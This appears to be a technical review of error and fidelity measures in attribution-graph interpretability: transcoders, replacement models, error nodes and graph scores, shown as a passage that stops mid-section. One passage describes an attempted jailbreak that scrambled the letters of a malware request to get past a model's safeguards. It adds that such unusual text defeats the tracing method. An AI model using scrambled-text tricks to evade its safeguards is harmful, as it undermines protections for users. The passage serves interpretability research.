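# Error, Fidelity and Prompt Coverage in Attribution-Graph Interpretability

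## What an attribution graph is and why it leaves a remainder

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the input, concepts active inside the model, and candidate outputs. Each arrow has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered the value of another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers at Anthropic published it in March 2025, and other groups have since rebuilt it for open models.

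To build an attribution graph, researchers train a simpler network to imitate part of the model, then draw the graph from the imitation rather than from the model itself. The imitation is imperfect, and whatever it misses appears in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. Most of the error and fidelity figures in this literature are meant to measure how much those nodes leave unexplained.

### Inside a transformer

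Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. It starts by turning each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves what was already there in place. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

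$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any depth equals the embeddings plus the sum of every attention and MLP output up to that point. Attribution depends on this sum because it lets an analyst ask how much each earlier component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The head then linearly transforms the earlier positions' vectors and copies them to the later position, scaled by these weights. For example, a head can bring information from the token "Dallas" to the last word of a sentence.

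The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons. A normalisation step, usually placed before each component, divides the vector by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and another function turns them into probabilities.

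### Why features instead of neurons

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions but for many more nearly perpendicular ones, so a model can store more concepts than it has neurons if it spreads each concept across many neurons and tolerates some interference. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for large models, citing Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause of polysemanticity, a neuron's label is a poor guide to its role on a given prompt.

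Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, called a sparse dictionary, that re-expresses the model's activity in a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for drawing these graphs, reports that there are often at least 32 times as many features as input dimensions. To label a feature, an analyst looks at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and at the output tokens it makes more likely. Many features match something with a name, such as a place, a word or a sentiment. Researchers hope features will be interpretable in this way, but the training objective rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

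The sparse autoencoder, the best-known sparse dictionary, reconstructs the same activations it takes in. This is useful for listing what a model represents, but awkward for working out how one feature gives rise to another. An autoencoder feature is usually a combination of many neurons, so an earlier feature affects a later one through the nonlinearity of each neuron, and the strength of the connection changes with every prompt.

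In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round this by changing the target. Their transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same token is then the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is computed from the trained weights.

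The idea was not entirely new, and Dunefsky and colleagues credit earlier proposals that nobody had followed up. They added evidence that the idea worked on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They rated 50 features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind each was, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable, which is best read as a draw. They also traced circuits by starting from one feature, keeping its strongest contributors, and repeating the step backwards through the layers. The attribution graph is a more systematic version of this procedure.

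### The cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic published its method in two papers on the same day. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique and tests it, mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

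The main change from the 2024 work is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there. The feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

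JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The sum in the second equation is the cross-layer part, in which features from all layers up to $\ell$ contribute to the reconstruction at $\ell$.

A per-layer transcoder, or PLT, keeps only the term $\ell' = \ell$. Each layer has its own transcoder, as in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues, and each feature writes to that layer alone. A 20-layer model needs only 20 decoder matrices with PLTs but 210 with a CLT, which has a separate decoder for every pair of source and target layers. The larger CLT is useful because models often carry or amplify the same concept through several layers in a row. A PLT graph shows this as a long chain of near-duplicate features, which a CLT can collapse into one. For Haiku, Anthropic trained a CLT with 30 million features in total.

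Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, which penalises differences between the true MLP outputs and their reconstructions. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. Because tanh levels off at one, all strongly active features add about the same amount, so the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. The factor $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert$, the size of the feature's decoder vectors, prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors to compensate. The researcher chooses the constants $\lambda$ and $c$.

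The remainder arises partly because reconstruction and sparsity trade off against each other. Letting hundreds more features fire on each token would improve the reconstruction but make the graph unreadable, so only a few can fire, and part of the MLP output goes unexplained. The dictionary's finite size also leaves a remainder. Ameisen and colleagues say that their dictionaries are not large enough to hold a feature for every concept the model might have, and they borrow the phrase "dark matter" for what is left over.

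### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

With a trained CLT, researchers can build the replacement model. They run the original model but replace the MLP's output at every layer with the CLT's reconstruction. Attention works as usual. After the first substitution, the residual stream differs a little from the original's, so the transcoder at the next layer receives inputs unlike those it saw in training, and the errors compound. The replacement model's output often differs from the original's.

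That is too loose a basis for explaining a particular answer. For one fixed prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original once on the prompt and record what happens inside. At every layer and every token position they compute the error vector

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell,$$

the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to produce, and add it back to the reconstruction. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. After these changes every activation and every logit equals the original's exactly.

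*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error terms account for whatever the transcoders miss. A transcoder with random weights would also match exactly, with nearly all of the computation in its error terms, so the match does not measure how good the features are. The match also holds only for the one prompt, because a different prompt has different errors and attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at a point and diverges from it elsewhere.

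The construction makes the interactions between features linear. The original model's nonlinearities are the MLP neurons, the function that produces the attention patterns, and the division that normalises each vector. The transcoder features bypass the neurons. Fixing the attention patterns reduces each head to a weighted sum with constant weights, and fixing the denominators reduces normalisation to multiplication by a constant. Only additions and fixed matrix multiplications remain between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

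The input to a feature *t*, before that threshold, is therefore a plain sum over the nodes that come before it, and each term of the sum is one edge of the graph:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}, \qquad A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between the two features on this prompt. The weight is the sum of the dot products between the target's encoder vector and the source's decoder vectors, each carried to the target along every available route (straight up the residual stream, or across positions through the fixed attention heads). Without attention, and with PLTs in place of a CLT, this reduces to the 2024 formula. An embedding or error vector has no activation to multiply by, so the vector itself replaces the scaled decoder.

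Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and connects to a "Texas" feature with weight 0.5, so it contributes 2. Another feature contributes 1.2, and an error node contributes −0.3. These three contributions make up the Texas feature's entire input, which is 2.9. If the feature's threshold is below 2.9, its activation is also 2.9.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, stress that edge values of this kind are exact, whereas earlier methods gave estimates, but only given the frozen attention patterns and denominators. The values therefore leave out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. One backward pass from a target node computes all its incoming edges, and a whole graph took Hanna and Ameisen seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two on one with 14 billion.

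### The Dallas prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

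The graph for this prompt has four types of node.

| Node | In the Dallas graph | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A token of the prompt, such as "capital" or "Dallas" | No | Yes |
| Feature | A feature active at one position, such as one for Texas | Yes | Yes |
| Error node | The unreconstructed part of one MLP output at one position | No | Yes |
| Logit | A candidate next token, chiefly "Austin" | Yes | No |

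Embeddings have no incoming edges because the computation starts with them. Error nodes also have none, because the transcoder doesn't explain where the error came from. The original MLP did compute that part of its output from something, but the error vector records only the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. An error node at the "Dallas" position can therefore increase a Texas feature's activation just as a Dallas feature can, but an analyst can't trace that influence back past the error node.

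Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, far too many to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they then sort related features by hand into groups, called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, merged three features that fired on the word "Digital", each tuned to a different capitalisation or context, because only the initial D mattered on that prompt. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of cases, so the groups are a matter of judgement. The diagrams in the papers therefore leave out the detail removed by pruning and grouping, as well as the information lost to the error nodes.

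For the Dallas prompt, the supernodes include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A "say" supernode consists of features that promote particular output tokens. One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". A shortcut also links Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so both candidate explanations were partly right.

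All this describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the account in Haiku itself, after settling their feature labels and groups. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" weakened and Texas stayed largely as it was. In the most telling test, they turned down the Texas features and turned on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate "Texas" step helps produce the original model's answer. It is much weaker evidence that the diagram is complete, because a real path can account for only part of the computation behind an answer.

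In a joint post of August 2025 by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same Dallas, Texas, Austin path in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, again with shortcuts beside it. They describe such graphs as "execution traces", which record how the model handled a particular prompt rather than how it stores facts about capitals in general. A later version of the Dallas graph, in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*, adds a node type for attention, which the original method leaves out.

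Researchers use four kinds of measure to describe how much a method like this captures. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstruction of them, relative to the size of the true outputs. Output agreement is usually measured as top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the replacement model, run without error terms, ranks the same next token first as the original model does. The graph scores, replacement and completeness, measure how much of the influence within a graph comes from tokens and features rather than from error nodes. Prompt coverage is the share of attempted prompts on which the graphs gave analysts a satisfying account of the mechanism.

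## How closely the replacement model matches the original

Researchers can measure reconstruction error and output agreement after training a transcoder and before drawing any graph. They measure reconstruction error one MLP at a time, using activations from the original model. For output agreement, they replace all the MLPs with transcoders at once and compare the final prediction with the original model's. A transcoder can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and both results depend on choices that the reported percentage doesn't show.

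### Reconstruction error and L0

For a single layer, the normalised reconstruction error is

$$\text{error}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^\ell \rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens of some test text. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always outputs zero scores 1. The denominator is there because some layers have much larger MLP outputs than others, and without it those layers would dominate any average.

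In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on an image-generating model and divided the error by the variance of the MLP outputs instead of their average squared size. The variance excludes any part of the output that is the same on every token, so it is smaller and gives a higher percentage error. If a constant vector made up half of the average squared size, an error of 10% relative to that size would be 20% relative to the variance.

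Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, had a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. These figures are ratios of squared lengths. Their square roots are about 0.34 and 0.47, so a typical error vector is about a third as long as the true MLP output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku.

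Both percentages are hard to interpret without L0, the average number of features active per token. L0 was 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku, in both cases fewer than one feature in 100,000. Allowing more active features lowers the error because the reconstruction is a sum of one decoder vector per active feature, and each extra vector can capture part of the output that the others miss. Suppose an MLP output consists of perpendicular components with squared lengths 50, 20, 10, 5 and a tail of smaller ones, totaling 100. Two features that capture the two largest components leave an error of 30%. A third feature reduces it to 20% and a fourth to 15%. Each additional feature helps less, and the sparsity penalty in training determines when the reduction in error is too small to justify another one.

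A replacement model that uses every MLP neuron as a feature has zero error but is no simpler than the original. Ameisen and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline, silencing all neurons below a threshold, and found that transcoders gave a much better combination of error and sparsity.

The choice of L0 therefore depends partly on how much clutter an analyst will tolerate. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for values in the low hundreds because those seemed to produce readable graphs. On Haiku, they raised the sparsity penalty as they enlarged the dictionary, since L0 would otherwise have grown with it. They could have reported a lower error by leaving the penalty alone. Larger dictionaries still lowered error without raising L0, which stayed roughly fixed on the 18-layer model and fell on Haiku.

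Haiku's error is 21.7%, nearly twice the small model's 11.5%, even though Haiku has more than twice as many active features. A higher error is expected, since a more capable model probably does more in each MLP. However, the 18-layer model and its transcoder were trained only on pretraining text, while Ameisen and colleagues trained the Haiku transcoder on a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data. Because of this difference, the gap in error does not measure only how much harder the larger model is to imitate.

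### Top-1 agreement and the confidence filter

An error's effect on the answer depends on its direction as well as its size, because later layers rely on some directions more than others. The obvious way to check the effect is to run the replacement model and compare its predictions with the original's. Ameisen and colleagues did this on short passages from an open collection of pretraining text. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two models ranked the same token first on 50% of passages.

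The test used only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens. This makes it harder than a test on ordinary passages, because a small error is more likely to change the top prediction when the original model is less confident. If the original gives its top token a probability of 95% and the runner-up 2%, their logits differ by ln(0.95/0.02), or about 3.9. With probabilities of 40% and 30%, they differ by only about 0.3. An error that reduces the difference by 0.5 would change the top prediction in the second case but not in the first.

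The size of the effect depends on how many confident tokens the filter removes. To use invented numbers, if the original is over 80% confident on 40% of the tokens it predicts correctly, and the replacement model agrees on 95% of those, then agreement over all correctly predicted tokens would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68% with the same transcoder. Dropping the passages that the original got wrong probably raises measured agreement, because a model's mistakes tend to be its least certain predictions and so the easiest to flip. Whatever the net effect, the 50% figure applies to moderately hard tokens and does not mean that the replacement model fails on half of all tokens.

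Top-1 agreement also ignores everything below first place. KL divergence compares the two models' whole probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the replacement model's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The two measures can disagree sharply. If the original splits its probability 60/40 between two tokens and the replacement model splits it 90/10, they agree on the top token, yet the divergence is 0.31. If the splits are 51/49 and 49/51, they disagree on the top token and the divergence is 0.0008. A third measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability a model gives to the token that actually came next. This shows whether the replacement model has become worse at predicting text, whichever way it differs from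 the original.

### How errors compound

To see how errors build up in the replacement model, write $f$ for an MLP, $g$ for a per-layer transcoder that imitates it, $x$ for the original input and $\tilde{x}$ for the input as earlier substitutions have altered it. The deviation from the original MLP output is

$$g(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \underbrace{g(x) - f(x)}_{\text{the layer's own error}} + \underbrace{g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)}_{\text{inherited error}}.$$

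Researchers compute reconstruction error on clean inputs, so it measures only the layer's own error. The error inherited from earlier layers can be large even when $\tilde{x}$ is close to $x$. A feature just above its threshold may switch off, or one just below may switch on, which pushes the next layer's input further off. Attention is not frozen in this model, so heads also compute their patterns from the altered vectors and may copy information from the wrong place. Ameisen and colleagues call output agreement a "hard" evaluation because one mistake anywhere can ruin the result.

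Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how much replacing MLPs with transcoders raises the loss of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained a per-layer transcoder for each layer while leaving the other layers intact. Replacing one MLP at a time raised the loss by an average of about 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the transcoder. Replacing all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. The four separate increases would add up to 0.52 to 0.76, so most of the rise is the sum of the individual increases and the rest comes from errors compounding across layers. Errors can compound across only four layers in this model, so it is reasonable to expect a worse effect in a model with 18 or more.

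Bushnaq and colleagues recorded how far through training the original model was when it first reached a given loss, which makes the loss figures easier to interpret. The finished model's loss was 2.71, and it had reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. Replacing all four MLPs gives a loss between 3.27 and 3.70, which the original model had reached before that 8% point.

Results are similar for image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing only the late layers of a vision transformer kept its performance close to the original's, with either kind of transcoder. Performance dropped when the replacement covered every layer and every position. The paper attributes this drop to the difficulty of imitating how early layers process image patches, so compounding errors may not fully explain it.

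One remedy is to train the transcoders on the altered inputs they will actually receive. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried this, and their results suggest that close output agreement is not enough to show that each layer is a faithful copy. Transcoders trained with errors flowing from layer to layer raised the loss by as little as 0.32 when tested the same way, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when each one read clean inputs from the original model, which should have been easier. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.18 on clean inputs and by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could propagate. Faithful copies of the MLPs would score about the same in both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that later transcoders had learned to cancel the errors of earlier ones, which improves the output without making any single layer a better copy.

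They were comparing transcoders with their own method, which splits up the model's weight matrices instead of imitating its MLPs and raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. They therefore have a stake in the comparison, but they also report that the best transcoders beat their method when training and testing conditions matched. The transcoders in these tests learned to match the model's final output, whereas Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct each layer's MLP output from clean activations. Their transcoder was not exposed to its own accumulated errors in training, so it could not learn to cancel them. The 50% figure is low partly because they did not train the transcoder to raise it.

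### Why 98.7% and 50% cannot be ranked

Much higher agreement figures have since appeared for open models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% top-1 agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, using per-layer transcoders released by Hanna and Ameisen. The 4B and 8B models reached 97.3% and the 14B model 98.7%. Average KL divergence ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0026. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the replacement models almost always choose the same top token as the originals, while the one Anthropic built a year earlier does so half the time.

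The prompts explain some of the difference. Mao and colleagues study how a language model manages a store of facts about a user. They tested agreement on 50 prompts for each of three operations: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from memory. Every prompt follows a fixed template and stops partway through a piece of structured output. For the decision step, the next word should be one of four options (add, update, delete or none). With so few plausible continuations, the top token often leads by a wide margin, and Ameisen and colleagues filtered out cases with wide margins.

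The sample is also small, at 150 prompts per model (50 for each of three operations). Match rates across the four model sizes range from 97.3% to 98.7%, a difference of two prompts (146 versus 148 matches). The KL figures cover only the 100 highest logits at one position in each prompt.

A more basic uncertainty is whether Mao and colleagues corrected the errors in this test. Their account refers only to "the replacement model", but the next passage describes the error-corrected local replacement model they used for tracing circuits. If they tested that version, it should have matched the original on every prompt. The few mismatches would then come from something like rounding, since they used 16-bit arithmetic, which is coarse enough to flip a near-tie, and the 98.7% agreement would not be evidence of how well the transcoders work. If they tested the model without correction, the agreement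 is a strong result on a narrow set of prompts.

The divergences look small for an uncorrected model. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the loss rise by at least 0.56 after four replacements, and the Qwen models have between 28 and 40 layers. But loss on general text and divergence on templates are different quantities, so the comparison is only a reason to suspect that the errors were corrected. Mao and colleagues use the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no fact-extraction circuit in the smallest model, and that argument works only if the errors were left uncorrected.

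| | Ameisen and colleagues | Bushnaq and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer research model | 4-layer model, 67 million parameters | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | Cross-layer, 10 million features | Per-layer, trained one layer at a time | Per-layer, 163,840 features in each layer |
| Prompts | General text; original correct, under 80% confident | General text | 150 templated prompts per model |
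| Errors corrected? | No | No | Unclear |
| Result | 50% top-1 agreement | Loss up by 0.56 to 0.99 | 97.3% to 98.7% top-1 agreement |

Each column covers a different model and a different set of prompts, and only Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. A fair ranking would need several transcoders for the same model, run without correction on the same unfiltered text and reported at the same L0.

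### What the error contains

The content of the error matters as well as its size, because error from concepts that the dictionary hasn't yet learned should shrink as dictionaries grow, while error that sparse features can't express would remain. Most research on what the error contains used sparse autoencoders, so the next few results may not carry over to transcoders.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether an autoencoder's error can be predicted from its input. Using existing autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to its error vector on 150,000 activations, then tested the map on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. It would have explained none if the errors were noise unrelated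 to the input. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear probe usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Engels and colleagues infer from this structure that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activations.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that the linear map predicts and the part it doesn't, and measured how each changed with dictionary size. The predicted part shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contained features not yet learned. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the unpredicted part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude. In some other layers it fell a little. Gao and colleagues (2024) had found that autoencoder error follows a power law in dictionary size plus a constant, so it levels off above zero. The unpredicted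 part may account for that constant. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating when they suggest it would stay level in dictionaries larger than any yet trained.

Two experiments by Engels and colleagues suggest that this split is more than a statistical convenience. In the first, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, but the second experiment gives stronger evidence. It kept the dictionary fixed and chose active features with a slower, more accurate search. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, while the unpredictable part hardly changed. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens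 as smaller ones, so an average error can hide contexts that stay hard at every size.

The persistent part of the error also hurts performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, it recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such errors do more damage than random noise of the same size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, and he called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about two million tokens and got the same result, but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.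 A direction chosen uniformly at random lies mostly along those in which activations vary little, and the model's output is less sensitive to changes there.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore built noise with the same shape as real activations. In one version, they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Against this baseline, the autoencoder's errors were no longer unusually damaging on average, and in the sixth layer the two did nearly equal damage. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which is a slightly stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make, because they found considerable differences between layers that they could not explain.

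Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of how closely the replacement model matches the original. Squared distance counts every direction equally, but the model is more sensitive to some than others, so two errors of 10% can have quite different effects on its output. Lee and Heimersheim give the example of autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, which generally have a high reconstruction error but a low KL divergence from the original output.

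There is less evidence on transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reduced the error at every size they tried, so missing features probably account for some of it. But some features in a larger dictionary just split up features that a smaller one already had. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger. Transcoders also have a source of error that autoencoders lack, because they have to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. That prediction can be wrong even when the dictionary has a feature for every concept involved. None of the experiments that split the error into predictable and unpredictable parts used transcoders, so it is still unknown whether transcoder error also levels off above zero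 at an L0 low enough for a readable graph.

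## Error nodes and the two graph scores

Reconstruction error and output agreement describe how a transcoder performs across many passages. The replacement and completeness scores apply to a single graph and measure how much of the influence on one output comes from error nodes. That share can't be calculated from reconstruction error, because an error vector affects a feature only to the extent that it aligns with the feature's encoder vector. If the two are perpendicular when the error reaches the feature, the edge between them is zero, however large the error is. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that training a transcoder end to end, instead of on reconstruction alone, could reduce the weight of error nodes even if the reconstruction error stayed the same.

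### How an error node ends a trace

The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes, one for each of the 17 MLPs at each token position.

One of the published graphs shows how error nodes limit an analyst. The prompt introduces an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the model completes its acronym, "DAG", partly through a feature labelled "say DAG". Six error nodes feed into that feature, all at the last token, one for each layer from 10 to 15. Four raise its activation and two lower it. An analyst can trace the feature's other inputs further back, for instance through "say D" features to the word "Digital", but cannot trace the six error nodes any further.

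One missing feature can stop an analyst from tracing a long path through a graph, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". They describe a graph for an analogy between capitals and countries, drawn with per-layer transcoders, that contains a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features. If the transcoder at one of those layers had no Copenhagen feature, that layer's contribution would go into its error node, and an analyst working backwards would lose the path there, even if every earlier transcoder had captured it.

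In the worst case they report, error nodes hid almost everything of interest. The prompt was an attempted jailbreak that scrambled the letters in a request for malware to get past the model's safeguards, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, where the model's reply begins. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace what had activated the refusal features.

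That leaves at least two explanations. The model may have unscrambled the words and recognised a harmful request, or it may have reacted to the strange spelling without working out what the words meant. The difference matters because a model that reacts only to spelling would also refuse harmless requests full of typos. The graph shows that refusal features fired, but we could have guessed that from the refusal itself.

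Ameisen and colleagues don't find the result surprising. Text like this is far from the typical prompt, so the transcoder probably reconstructs it badly. People who attack models often use strange text on purpose, so the method may work worst on some of the prompts where an explanation would be most useful. They propose training the transcoder further on the kind of text under study, or finding a way to trace back from error nodes. Tracing back would show an analyst which tokens and features the unexplained part depended on, but not what it represented.

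Most graphs are not this bad. Hanna and colleagues say that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large proportion of its flow starts at error nodes. The two scores measure that proportion.

### From edge weights to influence

Both scores start from the graph's edge weights. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight, then divide each node's inputs by their total so that they sum to one. The Texas feature from the earlier example has inputs of 2 from a Dallas feature, 1.2 from another feature and −0.3 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 3.5, so the shares are 57%, 34% and 9%.

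Write these shares in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up such products, so an entry of $A^2$ is the total strength of all two-edge paths from one node to another, an entry of $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The indirect influence matrix covers paths of every length:

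$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Every edge runs towards the output, so no path can loop back and the series stops after finitely many terms. Multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels everything except $I$, so the sum is the inverse of $I - A$. Subtracting $I$ then removes the paths of length zero. A program can therefore add up all the paths by inverting one matrix.

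A graph often has several logit nodes, because the model considers several next tokens. By default, the *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely tokens, or as many as it takes to reach 95% of the probability if that is fewer. A node's influence on the output is an average over these logits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$w_s = \sum_k p_k\, B_{k,s},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of logit $k$, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. If the model gives "Austin" 90% and "Dallas" 3%, the score depends almost entirely on how well the graph accounts for "Austin". The library can also build a graph for the difference between two logits, which explains why the model preferred one token to another. A score for that graph would answer a different question from a score for either token alone.

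A small example shows the arithmetic. It has one embedding, two features, one logit, and error nodes that appear together in a single column.

| Target | From the embedding | From F1 | From F2 | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

F2 has only a direct edge to the logit, so its influence is 0.6. F1's direct edge contributes 0.3 and its path through F2 contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for a total of 0.72. The embedding acts only through F1, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. Error enters at the logit, F2 and F1, and contributes 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.424.

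Ameisen and colleagues tested this measure of influence on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn and recording how far the model's output probabilities moved. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. Counting indirect paths therefore improves the prediction, at least for features, but the test could not cover what the error nodes represent.

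### The replacement score and the completeness score

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at embeddings rather than at error nodes:

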